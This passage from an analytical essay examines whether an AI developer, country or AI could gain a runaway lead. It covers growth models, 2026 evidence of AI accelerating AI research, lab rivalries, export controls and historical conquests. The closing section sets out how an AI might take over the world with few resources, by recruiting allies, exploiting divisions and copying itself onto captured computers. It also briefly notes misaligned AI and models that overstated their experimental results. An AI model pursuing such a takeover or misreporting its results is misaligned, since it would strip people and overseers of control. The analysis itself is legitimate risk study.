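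Even a country that succeeded might not stay ahead. Once it reached the limits of technology, its growth would slow and the others could catch up. Davidson suggests that it could make its lead permanent by claiming resources in space, as a player who expands early in a 4X game claims land. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches Earth. If a country with 90 percent of world output took 90 percent of the solar system's resources, others could copy its technology but never get an equal share of the energy. Davidson is unsure whether a country with 60 percent of output could take much more than 60 percent of those resources.

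Davidson also considers whether one company could outgrow the world, and thinks this unlikely but surprisingly plausible. The company would first need a monopoly on the most advanced AI, and then more than half of the world's physical capital before it lost the monopoly. He estimates the existing stock of factories, machines and other productive capital at about $400 trillion. A company that started with $1 trillion would pass that after nine doublings. This would take nine months if capital doubled every month, but about nine years at Davidson's own estimate of one doubling a year soon after AGI. He later added that faster doubling seemed more likely if a software intelligence explosion came first. At either rate, governments would have at least nine months to notice, and they would have a strong reason to step in.

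### Decisive economic advantage

Davidson's argument depends on one economy being larger than the others. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a study for the American research organization RAND, models the gap between a leading bloc and a following one. Sytsma defines the leader's advantage as decisive if economic feedback keeps widening the gap until nothing the follower can realistically do will restore the balance in time. The definition depends on the direction in which the gap is moving, so even a small gap can qualify, while a large one may not. Having such an advantage does not imply that the leader can coerce anyone.

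The model tracks how far ahead the leader is in technology, in deployment (how widely the economy uses AI) and in hardware such as chips and data centres. Sytsma measures each gap as the logarithm of the ratio between the blocs, so a steady gap means a steady relative lead. The leader begins with a head start that lasts between three months and two years and then fades. If there is enough hardware, the gaps in technology (x) and deployment (z) then change as follows:

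dx/dt = λx·x + β·z

dz/dt = ρ·x + λz·z

The terms λx and λz are normally negative and measure how quickly each gap closes by itself, as the follower copies the leader's technology or adopts AI more widely. With λx at −0.14, half of the technology gap disappears in about five years. The term β measures how strongly wider use improves a bloc's technology, by giving it more data and experience. The term ρ measures how strongly better technology encourages wider use.

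The two gaps therefore feed each other. They widen together if

β·ρ > λx·λz

or, in words, if learning times the deployment feedback exceeds the product of the two decay terms. Suppose both decay terms are −0.2, and the leader is 28 percent ahead in both technology and deployment. If investment adjusts quickly, its income is then about 1.65 times the follower's. With β and ρ both at 0.1, their product is 0.01, less than the 0.04 on the other side, and the income lead shrinks to 7 percent after 20 years. With both at 0.3, the product is 0.09, and the leader becomes about four times as rich after ten years and 40 times as rich after 20.

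A lead can widen through a loop that Sytsma calls the development flywheel, even if technology spreads to the follower and AI does not speed up its own improvement. The loop resembles the link between citizens and science in Civilization.

Scarce hardware can stop a lead from reinforcing itself, because a bloc cannot use more AI than it has chips to run. But the leader can spend its higher income on chips, use them to deploy more AI, learn from that and earn still more. If this reinvestment is strong enough, the shortage protects the leader instead of helping the follower. When hardware is plentiful, slow investment delays the widening of the gap but does not prevent it.

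If λx is positive, a technology gap widens by itself. Sytsma uses a positive λx to represent an intelligence explosion, in which the bloc with better AI also improves its AI faster. The feedback depends directly on the size of the lead, as the number of extra players does in Positive Feedback Basketball.

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values chosen at random from wide ranges. The blocs were moving back towards equality in 20 to 24 percent of the runs, depending on the length of the head start and the speed of investment. The leader became at least 100 times as rich as the follower within 20 years in 39 to 62 percent, which would require its income to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower's. In the remaining runs the gap was widening but had not reached a hundredfold, and on average the leader was only about 30 percent richer after 20 years.

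Of the runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 96 percent had a positive λx, and these took about ten years on average to reach it. Nearly all the others depended on reinvestment in hardware and took longer. Only two runs reached the gap through the flywheel alone.

Sytsma also tested what the follower could do once the leader was five times as rich. One policy, full-stack denial, combines controls on advanced chips with measures that make it harder for the leader to learn from using AI and to build more hardware. Another, ecosystem containment, discourages other countries from using the leader's AI, for example through technical standards and government purchasing rules. The table shows how often each policy prevented a gap that would otherwise have reached a hundredfold.

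| Policy, starting at a fivefold gap | Averted with an intelligence explosion | Averted without one |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Medium denial | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Strong denial | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Strong containment | 0.8% | 19.3% |

In the runs with an intelligence explosion where strong denial failed to prevent a hundredfold gap, it delayed the gap by only 1.3 years on average. Starting earlier helped, but even the earliest strong denial worked only about a quarter of the time. These results give some support to the claim that rivals cannot stop a leader, but less to the claim that the outcome is settled before it is visible, since everybody would notice that one bloc was five times as rich as the other.

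Sytsma concludes that acting early may matter more than acting forcefully, but the results without an intelligence explosion do not fit this conclusion well. In that case, strong denial prevented three times as many hundredfold gaps as weak denial that began at the same point, and starting earlier made little difference. These figures come from only about 80 runs.

It is hard to see how a follower could carry out full-stack denial, because export controls on advanced chips are usually imposed by leaders on followers. The follower would have to control something the leader needed, such as a factory or a mineral. The model also leaves out the possibility that the leader could retaliate.

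### What the hundredfold gaps depend on

The results are not forecasts, as Sytsma warns, because the range chosen for λx forced most runs to diverge, whatever the other values were. Each run draws λx from between −0.30 and 0.50, with every value equally likely, so about 62 percent of runs assume that technology gaps widen by themselves. No other loop in the model can reverse this, because λx already includes the follower's catching up in technology. Among the runs with a negative λx, a little over half moved back towards equality.

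By Sytsma's counts, roughly 78 percent of runs with self-reinforcing technology reached a hundredfold gap, compared with about 5 percent of the rest. These figures are more useful than the overall share because readers can combine them with their own estimate of how likely an intelligence explosion is. Someone who accepts the rest of the model but gives self-reinforcing technology only a 10 percent chance would expect a hundredfold gap about 12 percent of the time. With a 50 percent chance, that rises to about 41 percent.

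The length of the head start made a smaller difference. With slow investment, increasing it from three months to two years raised the share of hundredfold gaps from 39 to 58 percent. A short head start was often enough to produce a gap that large because most of the widening came from feedback.

The ranges for the other feedbacks also favour divergence. Sytsma found no historical evidence on how strongly deployment improves AI, or how strongly better AI increases deployment, so let both β and ρ take any value from 0 to 1. Their product is 0.25 on average, while the product of the decay terms cannot exceed about 0.11. Most runs would therefore meet the flywheel condition if hardware were unlimited. Scarce hardware is much of what keeps the blocs from diverging, so the results depend heavily on Sytsma's choice to represent hardware as a single quantity that covers chips, data centres and energy.

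The most important number is the upper limit for λx, which Sytsma derives from the work of Eth and Davidson. AI software has recently doubled in effectiveness about every six months, and automated research might make this four times as fast. Sytsma assumes that half of the software progress matters for the wider economy, and that a quarter of the leader's extra speed remains after others copy its advances. This gives an upper limit of about 0.5 a year on the logarithmic scale, which means the leader's technology would grow relative to the follower's by about 65 percent a year.

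But this is an estimate of a constant difference in growth rates, whereas λx grows in proportion to the existing gap. Suppose the leader's technology starts 28 percent better. After ten years, it would be about 190 times as good with a constant advantage of 0.5 a year, but 13,000 trillion times as good with λ at 0.5, even without the other loops. The simulation only has to pass a hundredfold lead, so this absurd number does not appear in the results, but this kind of feedback quickly goes beyond anything the estimate can support.

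How well the strongest policy works also depends on this range. Strong denial lowers λx by 0.06, so it can make a technology gap shrink by itself only if λx started below 0.06, as about an eighth of the positive values do. Strong denial therefore does poorly against intelligence explosions partly because of how much denial Sytsma assumed was possible.

In Sytsma's model, a follower copies the same percentage of the gap each year whether the leader is twice or a thousand times as advanced. Real followers might catch up faster as they fell further behind, because they would have more to copy. Sytsma acknowledges in a footnote that adding this would make fewer runs diverge and would eventually stop the gap from growing, though perhaps only when it was very large.

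The estimate of 0.5 a year also assumes that only the leader automates its research. If the follower did so a year later, the leader's technology would by then be about 2.1 times as good as the follower's, instead of 1.28 times. The ratio would keep rising after that only if progress kept accelerating for both, which again depends on whether r is above 1. Sytsma's model tracks only the gap between the blocs. Tracking each bloc's technology separately, as Kokotajlo does with his two cars, would allow a model to include the moment when the follower speeds up.

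Some of the model's simplifications could make the leader look too strong or too weak. The model has no explicit trade in goods and services between the blocs, so the follower cannot buy the leader's AI services. Buying them might make the follower richer but might also discourage it from developing its own. The model also has no third country that could join either side. In Davidson's argument, a change of alliance could decide which bloc has more than half of world output, and therefore which one pulls ahead.

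Sytsma also assumes that AI always does what its operators want. In the runs with the fastest feedback, AI does nearly all the work in the leading bloc and improves itself faster than the follower can respond. If that AI were misaligned, the leading bloc could be 100 times as rich as the follower while its own government and people controlled none of the wealth.

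## Whether leads have grown in AI development and in history

Almost every hundredfold lead in RAND's simulations occurred in a run where the bloc with better AI also improved it faster. By late 2026, AI companies and outside evaluators were publishing estimates of how much AI was speeding up AI development. These estimates help test whether gains make further gains easier. Whether the leader outgrows its rivals needs separate evidence, because one company can double its speed while its competitors do the same.

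### How much AI speeds up AI research

As recently as 2025, experts disagreed about what AI's growing role in research meant. *When AI Builds AI*, a report by Newman, Khan and colleagues on a workshop that July, describes some observers who expected full automation and very rapid progress, and others who saw AI as one more software tool.

The most detailed evidence since then concerns Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Staff from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI, worked there for 11 weeks between August and October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October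 2025, though a speedup of about 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

Most of the published evidence comes from an index called AECI, which combines a model's scores on many tests. Anthropic's scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, so each year now brings nearly two years of progress at the old rate. Other analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. If METR includes models from all developers, the estimate falls to 1.4. This may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, making the later rise look steeper than it was.

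The trend also rests on few models. Anthropic fitted the earlier line to eight, which improved by about 13.6 points a year. Claude Mythos Preview then scored 5.8 points above the line, or about five months of progress, but the later Claude Opus 4.7 was only one point above it. So the public models could show a single jump instead of a lasting change of pace. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that Anthropic's unreleased models rule out a single jump. Adding recent ones raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

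In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR's staff guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. They were confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in computing power, but thought that other factors had probably helped to start it in late 2025. They found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people. Outsiders cannot check much of this because, as METR disclosed, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

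Doubling the rate of AI progress requires speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. (Cotra works at METR but was not involved in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.) Models improve through more computing power and better software. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. If computing power still contributes one, software has to contribute three to double the total from two to four.

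Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If their work and their experiments matter equally, they must do nine times as much work to triple the pace of software progress without more computing power. Allowing for uncertainty at both steps, Cotra gets a range of four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so Cotra guesses that the researchers must by now be about ten times as fast. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times.

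Self-reports of this kind can be badly wrong. In a METR trial published in 2025, experienced programmers thought AI tools had made them 20 percent faster, but they had taken 19 percent longer. The tools are far better now, but that doesn't make people better at judging them. Kwa (2026), also at METR, started instead from Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa calculated that AI coding tools had more than doubled researchers' output if the code was as good and as concise as before. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagreed.

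An intelligence explosion requires the rate of progress to keep rising, so a single doubling is not enough. As the easier ideas run out, researchers need increasing help from AI just to maintain the new pace. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

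OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines the company's own work, covering how much its staff use AI agents, how they spend their time, and how much code and how many experiments they produce. In October, agents completed an estimated 46 percent of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of tasks that involved coding the systems that run finished models.

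This success rate does not measure speed. Even if AI did 46 percent of all research work instantly, a project would finish only about 1.85 times as fast if people did the rest at their previous pace. OpenAI's figure also covers only tasks that its researchers chose to hand over. The spending is a clearer sign of positive feedback. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, and the heaviest users up to $23,000, so a company with more revenue or more chips can give its researchers more AI help.

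By contrast, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant acceleration of AI research as a whole, though AI had automated some parts of it. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) adds that Google's internal capability index had risen steadily, and that people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. Google attributed the unusually good score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and organizational investment.

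At the end of November, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to contradict this. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports that he called recursive self-improvement, or AI that helps build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he was explaining both better models and a faster schedule, with four Gemini 4 models in five weeks. He did not say that the process ran without people. The situation may have changed since October, but an interview is weaker evidence than an index, and a company can release models more often without improving them faster.

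In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI tested whether two models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol had achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 had achieved 2 percent, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method. These results are compatible with METR's findings, because a researcher who has the important idea can still test it much faster with AI's help.

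In the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), all the forecasters now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow AI development a great deal. Earlier, even the forecaster who expected it soonest gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up one company's research, so the forecast does not independently confirm that acceleration.

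### Gaps between the leading companies

If AI had doubled Anthropic's speed and left everyone else's unchanged, Anthropic would have gained almost a year on its rivals since October 2025. Public tests show no gain that large. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gave Google's new model 53 points on its index of AI capability, level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Google's previous large model had scored 30, and its best smaller one 41, so Google closed a gap of at least 12 points with one release.

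The ranking of models can also depend on the test setup. ARC-AGI-3 measures how well a model figures out unfamiliar environments. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 percent on the standard version. ARC Prize, which runs the test, announced the same month that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent on that version but 100 percent with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models.

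Earlier leads did not last. OpenAI was clearly in front when it released GPT-4 in March 2023. A year later, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models. According to Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025*, the gap between the top and tenth-ranked models on the site fell from 11.9 to 5.4 percent in about a year. The equivalent in a 4X game would be an early leader meeting several empires of its own size soon after the game began.

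Revenue is changing faster than test scores. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, finds that OpenAI's revenue has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. At those rates, Anthropic would catch up from half of OpenAI's revenue in about eight months. Todd describes a flywheel in which revenue pays for more computing power. This has not locked in OpenAI's early lead, because Anthropic also uses its revenue this way and has been growing faster. If the difference in growth rates lasted, Anthropic would eventually have a large lead, though revenue rarely keeps growing tenfold a year for long.

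### Open models and Chinese models

The gap in Chatbot Arena ratings between American and Chinese models narrowed sharply after the start of 2024, according to the *AI Index*. So did the gap between closed models and open ones, which anyone can download and run.

| Comparison | January 2024 | February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Best American model and best Chinese model | 9.3% | 1.7% |
| Best closed model and best open model | 8.0% | 1.7% |

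With ratings of around 1,300 points, a gap of 9.3 percent means that people prefer the American model about two thirds of the time, while at 1.7 percent they prefer it about 53 percent of the time. Some of this narrowing may come from the test, because once two models both answer everyday questions well, people have little reason to prefer either, even if one is much better at long research tasks.

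Epoch AI avoids some of this problem by measuring how long followers take to match a leading model's overall capability. In October 2025 it estimated that open models were about three months behind on average. In January 2026 it found that Chinese models had been about seven months behind American ones on average since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. The two estimates differ partly because the open models included some American ones. At the end of 2026, the best open models were Chinese and still some months behind the best closed ones.

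As with Kokotajlo's two cars, the gap in capability can grow while the delay in months stays the same. If progress is now twice as fast, a follower seven months behind has as much ground to make up as one that was 14 months behind at the old speed. Whether seven months is too far behind depends on what the leader can do in that time.

The United States leads China by much more in computing power than in model performance. In a survey of AI supercomputers in early 2025, Epoch AI found about 75 percent of the total computing performance in the United States and 15 percent in China. The survey covered only a fraction of the world's machines, so the shares are approximate. Chinese developers evidently achieved a lot with about a fifth of the computing power. But if automated researchers become the main source of progress, the number of chips available to run them will matter more than it did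 when human researchers had most of the ideas.

### What the public cannot see

All these comparisons use released models, and the leading companies have stronger ones that they have not released. Suppose an American company uses its best model privately for four months before selling it, while its Chinese rival releases each model immediately. A public gap of seven months would then mean a real gap of 11. If only the Chinese company held its models back for four months, the real gap would be three. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted by Mowshowitz, adds that companies can run their models with vastly more computing power than the public can, so even the same model may be worth more to its developer.

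Outsiders also can't rely on a company to announce a change in speed promptly. In August 2026, Anthropic told the public that AI was making its research faster, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) explains that the private version of the report was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but the company conceded that the true figure might be above 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that models from mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

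In an amended stock market filing in November, Anthropic said it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models. A rival or government relying on the August statement would have had an outdated idea of Anthropic's speed for about three months. This supports part of the fifth claim, since a lead can grow without outsiders seeing it, but it is not evidence that the outcome was already settled.

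Even tests of public models are becoming less informative. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure. When several models get nearly every question right, a test cannot show which one is ahead or by how much.

### Copying, hiring and chips

Followers can train their own models on another model's answers, a method called distillation. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The accusation comes from a competitor that also favours strict export controls. Even if accurate, it does not show how much of the Chinese models' ability came from Claude.

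Distillation works best for catching up. A follower cannot collect answers from a model that its owner keeps private, and it still needs its own chips and training methods. A leader can protect itself by withholding its best model, but then it loses the revenue that would pay for the next one. Withholding also does little good if competitors are selling models of similar quality, as with the technologies in Civilization III.

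Researchers also carry ideas between companies when they change jobs. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and it became one of OpenAI's strongest competitors. In 2025, Meta hired researchers from several rivals, reportedly offering some of them $100 million or more. But at the end of 2026 the strongest public models came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Hiring can spread a discovery quickly without moving the chips, data and teams that put it to use. A rich leader can also hire from its rivals, which widens the gap.

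Export controls are the main way a government has tried to protect a lead. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, though it has changed the rules several times. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that his company's problem was getting chips, not money. Some chips have also reached China despite the controls. PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (December 2026) reports that Huang, who heads the largest AI chipmaker, now believes that people are smuggling computers that contain its chips.

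The narrowing gap between models in 2024 does not show that the controls on chips failed, because nobody knows how good Chinese models would have been without them, and developers could use chips they had bought earlier. The controls also take years to have their full effect, since a shortage gets worse as the chips outside China improve.

Secrecy may be an easier way to protect a lead. Anthropic told METR that it had redacted information that "could accelerate other AI developers". OpenAI's graph for o1 is a reason to take that concern seriously. The redactions also make it harder for governments and the public to tell how large the lead is. A developer that wants to stay ahead therefore has a reason not to show outside inspectors what its model can do, unless the inspectors can keep it secret, as METR's did.

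### Proposals for shared limits

Leaders may also agree to slow down. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to do so in September 2026, according to Brinsa. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made a similar appeal that month and asked for mandatory safety rules. Neither company offered to stop alone. A developer that expects a rival to hurry has a reason to hurry too, as in the example of the two developers.

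At the end of November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a way around this. Companies would agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, November 2026). Pachocki suggested measuring ability by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

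The limits would apply to everyone, a little like the salary cap in American football, but the leader would reach them first and have to wait while the others caught up. A company in second place might therefore like the proposal for reasons unrelated to safety. If a strong competitor in China or elsewhere did not sign, it could use the wait to overtake the companies that did.

Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied within days in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026). He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but he thought perplexity was a poor measure because it misses much of what makes a model capable and companies could easily game it. He also thought it would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which can make a model better at tasks without making it better at predicting text. Scores in Civilization have a similar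 problem, since a player can win through tourism while everyone else is watching military strength. An agreement based on perplexity could fail even if everyone obeyed it, whereas agreements in Intelligence Rising usually failed because somebody broke them.

### How often rivals stop a leader

AI leads are only a few years old, so they provide little evidence about the third and fourth claims, that a leader can turn resources into control and that rivals cannot stop it. States have competed for much longer. According to balance-of-power theory, they tend to prevent any one state from dominating the rest by forming alliances against it or building their own strength. Much of the evidence for this comes from modern Europe, where coalitions defeated Napoleon and Hitler.

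*Testing Balance-of-Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth et al., 2007) presents eight case studies of other systems of states, covering more than 2,000 years and including the ancient Near East, the Roman Mediterranean and China before its unification. One state often came to dominate its system and stayed dominant for a long time. Overall, balanced and unbalanced systems were about equally common. Where no state dominated, balancing against the strongest state was often not the main reason.

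China is the clearest example of alliances failing to stop a leader. During the Warring States period, other states repeatedly allied against Qin, the rising power in the west. Qin made separate deals with them, bribed their ministers and attacked them one at a time. They also fought each other for territory, as Risk players do when they attack a weak neighbour instead of the leader. Between 230 and 221 BC, Qin conquered the six other major states.

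Other coalitions worked for a while. In 853 BC, about a dozen kings fought Assyria at Qarqar in Syria and seem to have halted its advance, but a little over a century later Assyria ruled the region. Around 30 of the many hundreds of Greek states joined the alliance against Persia's invasion in 480 BC. Most of the others stayed out or sided with Persia, but the alliance still won. A coalition can succeed without including everyone, but it may end up too small because each state would rather let others fight.

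Wohlforth and colleagues also found that states often failed to copy the leader's methods because reform threatened powerful people at home. Sometimes they did not know until late which neighbour was the real danger. Weak administration often limited the leaders, because a ruler who could not tax and govern conquered land gained little from it. Qin, by contrast, had officials who could turn new territory into grain and soldiers. New states could also enter the system from outside, which made it harder for anyone to dominate all of it. Both limits are mostly missing in a 4X game, where captured cities start working for their new owner within a few turns and the map never grows.

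We cannot estimate the odds for AI from eight case studies. The researchers had to decide where each system began and ended, and which states counted as balanced. The ancient rivals also had to copy a whole system of government, while an AI developer may need only a better training method, which it can learn in months. No ancient state had nuclear weapons, which let even a poor country such as North Korea threaten an attacker with enormous losses. An AI leader could be a hundred times as rich as its rivals and still not have Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage, unless its technology could disable those weapons.

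The cases give reason not to assume that rivals will unite in time. The administrative limits that past leaders faced might also matter less to a leader whose officials were obedient AI systems.

### Cortés and Pizarro

Most of Wohlforth and colleagues' dominant states had become strong before they took over. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), Kokotajlo chose examples of conquerors who had not. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, fell two years later. In 1532, Francisco Pizarro and 168 men captured the Inca emperor, Atahualpa. Kokotajlo argues that the Spaniards' technology was better but not enormously so, that they knew little about the places they invaded, and that they quarrelled among themselves. He argues that if such groups could take over empires of millions, an AI might take over the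 world without first having most of the world's resources.

One objection is that Cortés had many local allies. The historian Matthew Restall, in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), stresses how far they outnumbered the Spaniards. The people of Tlaxcala, old enemies of the Aztecs, first fought Cortés and then joined him. By the final siege, he had around 900 Spaniards and tens of thousands of local soldiers. Most of the winning army came from Mexico, so comparing 500 men with an empire makes the victory look stranger than it was.

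Disease also helped the Spaniards. In 1520 the Aztecs drove Cortés out of Tenochtitlan and killed hundreds of his men. Smallpox then spread through the city, killing the new emperor and many of the defenders before Cortés returned. In Peru, an epidemic had probably killed the previous emperor a few years before Pizarro arrived. His death led to a civil war between two of his sons, which one of them, Atahualpa, had only just won. The Spaniards did not plan either epidemic, so both were luck, like an opponent's collapse just before you attack in a strategy game.

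Kokotajlo's third example partly answers this objection. Starting in 1507, Afonso de Albuquerque's Portuguese forces captured Hormuz, Goa and Malacca, ports that controlled much of the trade in the Indian Ocean. The people there had long been exposed to the same diseases as Europeans, so epidemics gave the Portuguese no comparable advantage. Afonso's case suggests that a small force with better ships can seize the key points of a network, but this is less than Cortés and Pizarro achieved, since they conquered empires.

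The help from allies weakens the argument that a small party can win by itself, but an AI would not have to act alone either. It could hire people, make deals with governments or exploit quarrels between them. In 1519, the Tlaxcalans saw the Aztecs as the runaway leader and the Spaniards as useful allies. They did much of the fighting and received some privileges, but the Spanish crown ended up ruling them too.

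People also remember the expeditions of Cortés and Pizarro because they succeeded. In 1528, Pánfilo de Narváez landed in Florida with about 300 men, and only four survivors reached Mexico City eight years later. Hernando de Soto led a larger expedition through the same part of North America from 1539, found no empire to take over and died on the way. Counting only Cortés and Pizarro would be like judging an early attack in StarCraft only from the matches it won. To estimate how often a small force succeeds, we would need a list of all the expeditions that tried.

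Pizarro captured the Inca emperor in an afternoon, but the Spaniards took 40 years to finish the conquest, and several thousand more of them arrived in that time. The Incas rebelled in 1536 and besieged the Spaniards in Cusco for months, and an independent Inca state survived in the mountains until 1572. An AI that seized a government would have no home country to send reinforcements, though it might be able to copy itself onto any computers it had captured.
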